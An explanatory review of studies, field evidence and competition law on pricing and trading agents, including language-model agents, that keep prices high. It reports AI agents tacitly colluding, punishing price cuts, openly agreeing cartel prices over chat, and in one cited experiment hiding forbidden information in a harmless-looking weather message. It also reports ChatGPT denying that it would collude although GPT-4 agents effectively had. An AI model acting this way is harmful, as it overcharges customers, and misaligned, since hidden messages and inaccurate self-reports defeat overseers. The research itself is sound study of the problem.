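| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
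| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The theory of repeated games predicts the first two effects. A firm that values future profits too little to stay in the cartel will cut its price whatever a patient rival threatens. Data matters because a firm that cannot see its rival's price cannot tell undercutting from weak demand, so it cannot punish reliably.

The patience result gives customers little protection, though. Fish and colleagues also told agents in a prompt to prefer earlier profit to later. The average price was 1.685, against 1.689 without that instruction, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. A mild preference for early profit therefore barely changed prices in their market, and few firms would tell a pricing agent to ignore the future altogether.

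Changing the data an agent sees is a more practical way to influence prices, because every deployer has to decide what to show its agent. Bichler and colleagues compared a design that reads raw histories every round and sets high prices with one that reads summaries at intervals and sets nearly competitive prices. To find what caused the difference, they started from the first design and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each change. They measured prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (joint monopoly).

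Making the agent output probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the raw history with a summary, roughly halved the index. Doing both lowered it further, and the full summary-based design, with updates every 50 rounds, lowered it to 0.13. Shortening the raw history made no difference. Individual runs varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but what the agent sees clearly matters more than the form of its answer.

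The agents' notes fit this explanation. Agents that saw raw histories and rival prices discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes, compared with only 3–6% for agents that saw summaries without rival prices. The latter treat pricing as a search for the price that has recently earned the most. Bichler and colleagues could imitate their behaviour with a simple rule that mostly repeats the recent mix of prices, favours the profitable ones and rarely tries much higher ones. When two agents follow such a rule, their prices drift down towards cost.

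The long-run profit goal alone does not explain the high prices. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning methods in every combination, including each with itself, and ran each of the 28 resulting markets ten times for 10 million rounds. One method, PPO, explicitly learns to maximise total profit over many rounds, yet prices ended near cost in five of its seven markets.

A language-model agent can also lead a simpler rival to raise its prices. Bichler and colleagues matched one against a program that raised its price a step after every sale and lowered it a step after every round without one. From round 3, the agent charged the same price as the program. Customers split between the two, so the program made a sale each round and raised its price again. Both reached the price ceiling in round 21 and stayed there. A fast-learning rival that used the agent's visible prices was much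 harder to exploit. It priced a step or two below the agent and took 71% of the profit, and after about 200 rounds the agent gave up its high price.

### Markets with different models

Competing shops may well buy agents from different vendors. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran a four-firm market with the cheapest model from each of Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee tested 11 line-ups: four used a single model, six split the firms evenly between two models, and one used all four models. Each line-up ran 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

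When all the agents in a market used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a cartel, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and they lost sales. Customers did not benefit from this, even though an index based on profit would make the GPT markets look competitive.

Mixing models did not lower profits on average. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets, where each of the same models competed only against copies of itself, because Gemini opened at the highest price and settled highest. Markets with Claude were less collusive, because Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT firms were enough to keep any market from settling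 on a price.

Among the three models that sustained high prices, Gemini held the price up but earned the least, because the others charged a few cents less. If three firms charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 a round and each rival's falls to 0.08. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. This looks more like a price leader tolerating its followers than a strictly disciplined cartel, and an authority that pursued the firm that raised prices first would miss the firms that gained most.

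Bichler and colleagues saw a similar pattern when two agents used the same model but had different designs. One agent, working from raw histories, held its price at the ceiling of 0.36 over the last 100 rounds. The other worked from summaries but updated every round and could also see its rival's price. It matched the ceiling two-thirds of the time, charged one step less the rest, and took 66% of the profit. When the researchers hid the rival's price from the second agent, prices moved in cycles and averaged 0.26. This was still well above the cost of 0.10, even though the same kind of change had pushed prices towards competition when applied to both agents. The researchers ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the results show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

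Adding sellers does not reliably prevent collusion either. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell close to the competitive level with five agents, but Lee's four Claude agents kept most of the cartel profit, and the four raw-history agents that Bichler and colleagues ran together all stayed at the ceiling after round 74. Mixing different kinds of agents looks more promising for customers than mixing brands of language model. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning agent, the two never reached sustained collusion in 1,000 rounds.

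### Testing whether anyone enforces the price

Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's price from the previous round, as it would if agents punished price cuts. But a firm that cares only about today's profit will also usually cut its price when a rival does. Tran and Yu told agents to ignore all future profit, which left them no reason to punish a rival, and found the same pattern, stronger than GPT-4's.

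Tran and Yu's audit tests for punishment directly. They pause a simulated market and copy it, including each agent's history and notes and the random numbers that will influence the models' next answers. In the copy, they change one agent's price for a single round, for example by lowering it 10%. They then run both versions for several more rounds and compare the rival's prices.

Suppose both agents charge 1.81, and in the copy the audit forces one of them down to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy and 1.81 in the same round of the original, it has matched the full cut, so its response is 1. The response counts as punishment only if it is clearly larger than the 0.29 to 0.44 expected of a firm that maximises only its current profit, and if the cut is not profitable.

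As a check, the researchers told one model to punish undercutting, and the audit detected it. They also multiplied every price and cost by ten. This is like changing the currency, so the relative price level should stay the same whether the agents are colluding or competing. It changed in six of seven set-ups with open models. Qwen3-8B went from far above the monopoly price to just below it. These agents were apparently reacting to the size of the numbers in the prompt.

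Of the nine prompted pricing models that Tran and Yu audited, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched 10% cuts almost exactly, with a response of 1.01, and some of its plans included the rule "match the cut immediately next round". When the researchers rebuilt one high-priced market with the same history and plans but told the agents that only current profit counted, the response fell to 0.40. GPT-5.2 therefore matched cuts fully only when future profit counted, which is good evidence that the punishment was strategic.

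Even so, it seldom formed a stable cartel. Only two of its eight markets settled at cartel-like prices. One settled above the monopoly price, two settled at low prices, one had very unequal prices, and two still had falling prices when the run ended at round 100. The average profit was 14% above the competitive level, too small a difference to rule out chance. Fish and colleagues ran the same model for 300 rounds, so the markets that had not settled by round 100 may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

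The other eight models could have high prices without any punishment for undercutting. In the Qwen3-8B markets, agents kept prices high even though the best available undercut would have earned a firm nearly four rounds' worth of competitive profit over seven rounds, with hardly any reaction from its rival.

The audit also distinguished between agents that looked identical from outside. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself towards actions that earn more. One version trained against a rival that copied the agent's last price. The other trained against a rival that often undercut the monopoly price and would have stopped only if the agent had started a costly price war. When Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself, the agents in both pairs charged about twice their cost.

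| Rival during training | Profit, relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Effect of the cut on the deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the agent's last price | 1.50 times | 0 | +0.39 |
| Undercut the agent | 1.49 times | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The last column is in units of one round's competitive profit. The first agent had learned that undercutting brings retaliation, so it never undercut, but it had never learned to retaliate. The second had learned to match price cuts because matching was profitable during training, and that habit happened to protect a cartel when the agent played against a copy of itself. But only four of nine training runs produced agents that enforced the price, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable in the pairs that kept prices high. No language model in the study discovered that a price war would have stopped the undercutting rival, because the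 models almost never tried one.

The customer pays the same inflated price in both rows, but that price is likely to last longer in the second, where a firm that cuts its price by 10% ends up worse off.

### Dividing markets, bidding and talking

Two firms that sell the same products can also avoid competing by each leaving some products to the other. Suppose there are two products, each with the demand Q = 100 − P. Firm 1 makes the first for 20 a unit and the second for 30, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses how much of both products to sell, competition leads to a price of 50 for each product, and each firm earns 1,300 in total. If each firm stops selling the product that costs it more to make, it has a monopoly in the other, charges 60 and earns 1,600. The firms don't have to discuss prices, and withdrawing from a product with poor margins looks like good management.

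Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents divided a market with two firms, two products and unequal costs. Without communicating, each agent withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) built on that market and, according to Lee, found that pairs of models from different providers divided it about as much as pairs of the same model. However, the unequal costs make the division easy to find, because each firm can keep the product it makes more cheaply. Two firms with equal costs would have to settle which firm sells which product.

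In auctions, buyers collude by bidding low. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its bid. In a single auction, competition would push both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5% of the item's value on average. Two bidders who both offered almost nothing would each average 50%, so this is partial collusion at most. Agents told that higher bids win more often earned only 0.6%. One clause about bidding was enough to move money from the seller to the bidders, though each version ran only 12 times.

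A procurement tender reverses this auction, with suppliers bidding to do a job and the lowest bid winning. Suppliers' agents could keep their bids high for the same reasons that sellers' agents keep prices high, and the buyer, often a public body, would pay the difference. Fish and colleagues did not test tenders. Each contract may be different and the next one may be months away, which makes it harder to recognise and punish a low bid.

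Agents that can message each other sometimes agree on prices openly. The forum post *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports that in a simulated market with an optional chat channel, models from every major developer repeatedly formed cartels and set price floors. One agent proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Nobody had told the agents to collude, but the prompts described them purely as execution algorithms for maximising profit, which may have discouraged them from considering the law.

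In 2026 the company Andon Labs published a similar result involving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In its Vending-Bench simulations, language models run vending-machine businesses, and in the Arena version several models compete. As Fish and colleagues note, the models could communicate by means other than prices and did so to collude. The simulation is closer to a real firm's situation than a game in which models only set prices, since a real agent with an email account could collude in the same way.

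Collusion also requires agents to keep to their agreement. Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B agents in a simulated trading market send one message per round. About four in five messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and when an audit made one agent deviate, the others did not respond. The language of the simulation may also matter. In *Smart Agent Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) ran a two-seller market in English and in Portuguese and found that the language influenced the outcome.

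### From simulated markets to real ones

These results make it plausible that real firms could overcharge by accident. The prompts were ordinary, the models were commercial products, and the agents needed no special training. At one price change a day, 300 rounds take about ten months, and a shop could realistically keep using an agent for that long.

The experiments cannot show how common or how large the overcharge would be in real markets. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms started using language models for pricing too recently for much public data to exist. The simulated markets have a few sellers, steady costs, and demand that varies little or not at all. A real shop sells many products, runs promotions, and often cannot tell why its sales fell. This uncertainty makes a rival's price cut harder to detect, which should weaken punishment, but it could also keep an agent that rarely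 experiments from finding a profitable lower price.

Competition between deployers also affects which agents they keep using. When Fish and colleagues put a profit-prompt agent against an undercutting-prompt agent, the undercutting agent earned more. A firm that compared the two in its own market would tend to choose the undercutting prompt, and prices would fall, though not to the competitive level. A vendor that supplies both firms and tests its prompts on their combined profit would choose the profit prompt. Running costs favour customers a little, because the competitive design was the cheaper of the two that Bichler and colleagues tested, but this advantage will shrink as models get cheaper.

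A careful supervisor might not notice collusion, because the prompt would not mention it and the profits would look healthy. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered no, although GPT-4 agents had effectively done so in their simulations. Tran and Yu's audit is a better check and can be inexpensive. All their work with GPT-5.2 cost $109. But the audit requires a copy of the market, including the rivals' agents, and a deployer has only its own agent. The deployer could instead force a price cut in the real market and watch how competitors react, but it would have to separate their reaction from the effects of other events that week.

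## Pricing software in real markets and under competition law

Researchers cannot observe the same real market both with and without pricing software. They work from recorded prices, which also reflect costs, demand and good management, and they often don't know which firms use the software. The best evidence comes from German petrol stations, American apartments and sellers on Amazon, and all of it concerns software older than language-model agents. The petrol stations began using learning software in 2017, the rent data end in 2019, and the Amazon tools follow fairly simple rules.

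### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the national competition authority, which passes the data to apps that help drivers find cheap fuel. Pricing software can use the same data to detect a rival's price cut almost at once. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) estimated how such software affected margins, the gap between a station's retail price and the wholesale price.

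No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023), describes the method. The team measured how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals' changes, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they used a statistical test to find the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

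Simply comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because a station might buy software when it has a capable new manager who would have raised margins anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an *instrument*, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other link to the station's margin. Head offices often subsidise new technology, so a station may adopt because of its brand rather than its own circumstances. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

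That could still be the effect of better forecasting. A program that predicts when drivers will need fuel can earn more without weakening competition at all. But forecasting should also help a station with no rivals nearby, and it should help a station whose rival has no software. An earlier draft, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), compared these situations:

| Market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
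| The only station in its postcode adopts | Not statistically significant |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% |

Prices rose by 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted pricing software, which adds €2 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank. The final version identified adopters from a partly different set of pricing habits and included markets with three stations. It put the increase in margins at almost 40% where every station adopted.

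The timing also fits learned collusion. In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

Forecasting has trouble explaining this pattern, since it would have to be profitable only when every rival has it too. Other explanations remain open. If a brand's head office changed its pricing policy in the same months as it promoted the software, the instrumented estimate would attribute the policy's effect to the software. Brown and MacKay's fast firm also matches immediately when it is only maximising its current profit. The data do not show whose software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that a2i Systems' product spread widely in Germany, so some of these markets may have had two stations using one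 vendor's software instead of two programs learning separately. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

Clark and Ershov report that vendors told the industry that a large majority of customers let the software run without human intervention. At stations that did this, few supervisors would have seen a price before drivers did.

### American rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) matches landlords who adopted it or a similar product to rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Unlike the petrol researchers, Calder-Wang and Kim knew which landlords had adopted the software, because they had collected the names by hand from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles. By the end of 2019, landlords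 used such software in about a quarter of the apartment buildings in the study.

Recessions help to distinguish better forecasting from coordination among landlords. Software that forecasts demand well should cut rents quickly when demand falls, whereas landlords acting together would have no reason to charge less than everyone else. Landlords using the software charged lower rents than comparable landlords without it and filled more apartments during 2008–2010, but charged more and filled fewer during the recovery of 2014–2016. The software therefore improved landlords' response to demand, and renters benefited in the downturn.

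A boom is harder to interpret, because good forecasting and coordination both lead to higher rents. Calder-Wang and Kim next found that, in neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same product, adopters charged more and had lower occupancy, which better forecasting alone would not produce. Wider use of the competing product had no significant effect. However, rents would also have risen and occupancy fallen if landlords' costs had risen together in the neighbourhoods where the software was popular.

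To account for costs, the researchers estimated how many renters each building in ten cities would lose, and to which other buildings, if it raised its rent. These estimates imply one mark-up if each landlord maximises its own profit and a higher one if all users of a product maximise their joint profit. Subtracting the mark-up from the rent gives the landlord's implied cost. If a model is correct, unexplained variation in that cost should be unrelated to outside factors that affect only competition. RealPage owned one of the two main products and bought the other in December 2017. Before that purchase, the joint-profit model fitted better for each product. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products.

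Joint pricing added an estimated average of $25 a month per apartment in 2019. The software priced about 4.2 million apartments, and the researchers put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, though $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.3 billion a year.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' estimate was much larger, at $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Both figures use Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates, which the Council cites in its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024). By these estimates, a typical building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses 4.79% of its demand, but if all buildings raise rents by 1%, demand falls by only 1.93%. A profit-maximising landlord's mark-up, as a share of the rent, is 1 divided by the elasticity of demand with respect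 to rent, which gives 21% for a landlord acting alone and 52% for all landlords acting as one.

The Council interpolated linearly between the two elasticities, based on the share of local apartments that used the software. With a share of one quarter, the elasticity is about 4.08 and the mark-up about 25%. If costs stay the same, a rent of $1,500 rises by about $73. This simplified calculation shows how a figure near $70 can arise. It assumes that the software's users coordinate, so it measures what coordination would cost and is not evidence that it took place.

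Calder-Wang and Kim's evidence is indirect, because they had no access to the algorithms and inferred joint pricing from the size of the mark-ups. A PYMNTS article, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, points out that a full building cannot take in renters who leave a more expensive rival. Landlords with few empty apartments therefore compete weakly even without coordinating and gain little from doing so, which could explain why the rent effect is small. Low occupancy also need not mean a cartel, since a landlord may leave an apartment empty in case a better-paying tenant turns up next month.

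Sharing data can also change prices when each landlord pursues only its own profit, because landlords who know more about local demand will choose different rents. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this effect. It calculates the range of costs that would make the observed rents consistent with competition under any pattern of shared information. Rents that would require costs outside that range need another explanation, such as punishment of landlords who undercut. The work is preliminary, but it addresses information sharing, the explanation that the $25 estimate does least to rule out.

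### Repricing on Amazon

Automated pricing can also benefit customers. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff (2025) compared prices before and after sellers began using repricing tools, and found that those sellers' prices fell by 16.93% and prices in their markets by 9.67%. Most such tools undercut rivals, and when two of them undercut each other, the price falls quickly.

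Vendors responded with "resetting". Suppose two sellers' tools have undercut each other a penny at a time, taking a price from £20 to £12. Overnight, one tool raises its price back to £20. The other follows its rule and charges £19.99, and the undercutting starts again. Neither seller has contacted the other, and customers pay more on average than if the price had stayed at £12.

In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, the adoption of a resetting strategy eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. Musolff's model implies that the average price over a full cycle would be the monopoly price, but cycles were still rare in the data. The timing of adoption can also bias a before-and-after comparison, because a seller may buy a repricing tool when it already plans to cut prices, or start resetting when it expects demand to pick up. The resetting result is still strong evidence that a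 simple rule can raise rivals' prices, because those prices rose too.

### Why an overcharge may be lawful

The difficulty for competition law takes three steps:

1. The law forbids agreements between competitors. It does not forbid high prices that each firm sets on its own.
2. Pricing agents can reach high prices without an agreement.
3. Customers can therefore pay a cartel's price although nobody has broken the law.

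In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. British and European law also prohibit "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation, even if they never conclude an agreement. All three jurisdictions allow firms to watch a rival's price and respond to it.

The American lawyer Donald Turner gave the classic reason for this in 1962. Suppose a court finds that two petrol stations on the same road charge too much because each expects the other to match any price cut. The court cannot usefully order them to ignore each other, since competing stations also have to watch their rivals, so it would have to set the price itself. Evidence that the stations communicated gives the court specific conduct to punish and forbid.

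The claim that agents reach high prices "without an agreement" holds for only some arrangements, because it depends on what counts as an agreement. An economist may mean that nobody exchanged messages, while a judge may infer an agreement from shared data and a common supplier.

Ordinary cartel law was enough to deal with human cartels that used software. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two sellers of posters on Amazon, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. In the United States the Department of Justice prosecuted David Topkins over similar conduct, as Bristows recounts. People made these agreements before any program set a price, and the software only made cheating on the cartel harder by matching price cuts quickly.

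### Rivals with the same vendor

When competitors buy pricing software from the same vendor, each has a contract with that vendor. Lawyers call the vendor the hub and the firms the spokes. An illegal "hub-and-spoke" cartel also needs a rim, which is an agreement among the firms themselves, and plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of one.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, hotel guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same room-pricing software. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Caesars started using it in 2004, Wynn in 2008 and other hotels by 2010 or 2014. Purchases spread over a decade do not look much like a joint decision. The guests claimed that the hotels had agreed to use the software, and also that the separate licences, taken together, had raised prices. A lower court dismissed both claims, and the guests dropped the claim of an agreement on appeal, as Mondaq's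 *Algorithmic Pricing* notes.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the remaining claim on August 15, 2025. According to Wilson Sonsini's summary, a firm does not restrain trade by independently buying pricing software, even if it knows that competitors use the same product. The Department of Justice had argued for a broader rule, under which a vendor's proposal to act together, followed by firms signing up, can amount to an illegal agreement even if the firms never deal with each other directly, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025).

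A second appeals court reached the opposite result on July 29, 2026, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, in which guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels sued over software from the same supplier. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, became the first federal appeals court to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss. The lower court had found no allegation that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, but the appeals judges read the complaint as alleging that it processed each hotel's non-public data along with its competitors' data (Holland & Knight, 2026).

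Several law firms call this a split between the courts, and Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, expect that it may reach the Supreme Court. The split is narrower than it sounds, because the Ninth Circuit never ruled on the question before the Third Circuit, which was whether competing hotels had agreed among themselves. The guests in the Las Vegas case had abandoned that claim. The Atlantic City ruling also does not establish what the software did with anyone's data, because a court takes a complaint's allegations as true at this stage.

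RealPage settled the Justice Department's case in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from using competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent, and lets it train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old. RealPage also had to remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts.

These terms address one of two common complaints about shared pricing tools described by the Cato Institute (2026). One is that the tool passes on rivals' confidential information. The other is that a tool advising everyone will suggest similar high prices to them all, which a vendor could do with public data alone.

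State laws go further than the settlement. California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or not. It forbids using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing somebody into adopting its recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts suggesting that the firms did not act independently. They still have to show an agreement, except in cases of coercion.

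New York's rent law, which took effect on December 15, 2025, largely removes that need in cases against landlords. It covers software that collects rents or lease data from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such recommendations breaks the law, even without an agreement with another landlord. The first step of the puzzle therefore no longer holds in this industry. McQuade (2025) argues that such laws should target only the features that make RealPage's system harmful. A complete ban on rent software could also end the quick rent cuts that helped renters during the recession.

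British law gives the CMA more room to act on shared data. *AI and collusion*, the CMA's March 2026 guidance, notes that firms can break the law by exchanging sensitive information indirectly through an algorithm provider. That month the CMA also opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar over suspected exchanges of this kind, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*.

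### Separate agents, and agents that talk

The hardest case for competition law is one in which two shops use agents from different vendors and share no data, and each agent learns that price cuts are unprofitable. Each shop has acted alone, so an American plaintiff has no agreement to allege, and a finding that the agents punish undercutting would not establish one. AB 325 does not help either, because the shops have no common algorithm. The German petrol markets would be an example of this case if the stations used different software.

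Britain's CMA can also open a *market investigation*, in which it examines why competition works badly and can impose remedies without showing that firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. The remedies change how the market works in future and do not punish firms for past prices. This suits cases where nobody intended harm, but customers who have already overpaid get nothing back. A full investigation is also slow compared with the few months an agent may need to raise prices.

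Agents that message each other are easier to fit into existing law. In the simulated market described earlier, one auction agent proposed setting all prices at 63 and others complied, so the exchange had the form of an offer and an acceptance. Whether it counts as an agreement between the firms depends on whether the law treats the agents' messages as their deployers' own. American courts look for a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and a deployer could object that nobody at the firm knew about the scheme.

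That defence would probably fail. A company is normally liable for price-fixing by its sales manager even if the board didn't know about it, and a deployer that authorises an agent to set prices and contact other firms has delegated much the same job. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* rates the legal risk in Britain as high when agents exchange pricing signals or coordinate bids, even if no human gave an instruction at the time.

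Proving that agents colluded may be harder than establishing that the law forbids it. The CMA points to an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents told not to share sensitive information hid it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. Sellers can also communicate through prices. In the early 1990s the Justice Department accused American airlines of negotiating fares by announcing future increases, and withdrawing or revising them, in a shared fare database. Two agents could do something similar without a message channel by briefly raising and lowering their prices at night, and a court would have to decide whether those changes were communication or ordinary pricing.

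### What British and French guidance covers

Much of the recent official guidance on agents focuses more on consumers who deal with an agent than on whether agents may keep prices high together. The CMA's guidance of March 9, 2026, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, states that firms are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. On October 30 the CMA and the British regulators for finance, communications and data published DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on November 24, the CMA repeated that ordinary consumer protection rules apply to such products.

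Holding a firm responsible for its agent's illegal acts does not make a high price illegal. If two shops' agents learn separately to charge more, the shops are responsible for that conduct, but it may be lawful.

The CMA's advice on collusion is more concrete. Firms should keep rivals' confidential information out of their pricing, test how much the wording of a prompt changes a language model's decisions, and consider an explicit instruction against collusion. The CMA also offers leniency to firms that report their own cartels and up to £250,000 to informants. Both schemes rely on somebody knowing that a cartel exists. When agents have learned by themselves to keep prices high, nobody may know, so the CMA's own screening of market data matters more.

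In France, Opinion 26-A-05 examines competition among the companies that supply agents. The Autorité de la concurrence says suppliers mainly need access to a model, good data and computing capacity, and that agents are increasingly becoming platforms through which people reach other firms' services. It also recognises that agents can coordinate tasks with other agents. Such an opinion assesses a sector and does not rule on anyone's conduct, so it does not change the legal status of learned collusion.

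### Judging the algorithm instead of the agreement

Turner's reasoning assumed that a pricing strategy exists only in managers' heads. Investigators look for emails and meetings because they cannot observe the strategy itself. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Joseph Harrington argued that when software sets prices, an authority can examine and test the program. The law could therefore prohibit certain pricing rules, whether or not anyone agreed to use them.

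Harrington proposed using simulated markets to decide which pricing rules to prohibit. Researchers would let pricing algorithms learn, then separate the runs that ended in high prices from those that ended in competition. They would look for features that were common in the high-price runs and rare in the competitive ones, such as severe retaliation against a price cut. They would then forbid those features in the simulation and check whether prices fell and how much efficiency was lost.

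Critics worry that such a rule would punish good pricing. In the Q = 100 − P market, suppose both sellers charge 60 and one cuts its price to 54. A rival enforcing a cartel would match the cut or go lower. But a rival that cared only about today's profit would also go just below 54, because otherwise it would sell nothing. Immediate matching distinguishes collusion from competition only when products differ enough that a competitive firm would match only part of the cut and accept losing some customers. The test is therefore weakest for petrol, which provides some of the best field evidence of collusion, because nearby stations sell almost identical fuel.

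The prices that follow are more informative. A competitive pair would keep cutting toward 20, whereas Calvano and colleagues' agents punished the cut and then returned to high prices. An authority would have to run its test for many rounds and know the firms' costs and demand well enough to work out the competitive price.

False accusations would also be common if few algorithms collude. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 firms, of which 50 use a collusive rule, and its test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 45 firms correctly and 95 wrongly. Fines based on the test alone would lead firms to avoid any quick response to rivals, including the price cuts that customers want.

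Given these numbers, the test is better suited to choosing whom to investigate. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest this use for their own statistical test, and suggest that a positive result could also serve as a "plus factor", circumstantial evidence that helps a court infer an agreement from parallel prices. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, considered shifting the burden of proof if stronger evidence of algorithmic collusion emerged. Once an authority had found anticompetitive behaviour, the firm would have to prove that its algorithm had not contributed to it. Clark and Ershov report that the commission also considered extending liability to outside suppliers of the software.

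Language-model agents weaken Harrington's starting point because their pricing rule is not written down. The deployer's code may contain little more than a prompt and a call to another developer's model, and the same agent can react differently to a price cut depending on its earlier notes. An authority could still test the agent's behaviour, but it would need the prompt, the notes, the price history and the exact version of the model. If the developer has since replaced that version, the authority can no longer reproduce the decision it is investigating.

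## Trading agents, manipulation and flash crashes

Trading agents can hurt other investors in three main ways. They can trade so cautiously on what they know that prices carry less information and everyone else finds it harder to trade. They can push a price away from what an asset is worth and profit as it returns. They can also all sell at once, which may cause a *flash crash*, a rapid, deep fall in prices that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. The evidence that learning agents do the first two comes from simulations. Flash crashes have happened in real markets, but the best-documented one involved much simpler software.

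### Trading less to earn more

Suppose a share trades at 100 and two funds learn that it is worth 112. Each share they buy raises the price by 1, and both funds pay the final price for all their shares. If each fund maximises its own profit, each buys 4 shares, the price reaches 108, and each earns 16. If each buys only 3, the price reaches 106 and each earns 18. Both funds gain by holding back, although either could earn 20 by buying 4 while the other buys 3.

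When the funds hold back, the people who sell to them lose 36 in total instead of 32. Holding back also affects people who never trade with the funds, because the price reflects half of the good news instead of two-thirds. For example, a company that issues shares to build a factory raises less money than it should.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning agents would learn to trade less aggressively. In their simulated market, the agents know what an asset is worth and choose how much of it to trade. Noise traders place random orders. A third group of investors ignores short-term news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price and takes the other side of any remaining orders, trying to limit pricing errors and the cost of holding unsold assets. Each round has a new asset. The agents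 cannot see each other's orders, but they remember the last asset's price and value.

When there is little noise, the agents can use that memory to enforce a cartel. In the two-fund example, a price of 106 means both funds held back, and 107 means one did not. The agents learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price reaction and aggressively after a strong one. Aggressive trading lowers everyone's profit, so it punishes whoever caused the strong reaction. Economists call this a *price-trigger strategy*, and Green and Porter described it for ordinary firms in 1984.

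The agents reach this strategy with no information that they have rivals. Early on, they all trade at random, and large orders appear most profitable because the other agents' orders are often small. Soon every agent places large orders and profits fall. Through occasional experiments, the agents then learn that small orders earn more in rounds that follow a moderate price reaction. As more agents place small orders, moderate reactions become common, so small orders keep earning more. After a strong reaction, every agent still estimates that large orders are most profitable, and the large orders that follow act as the punishment.

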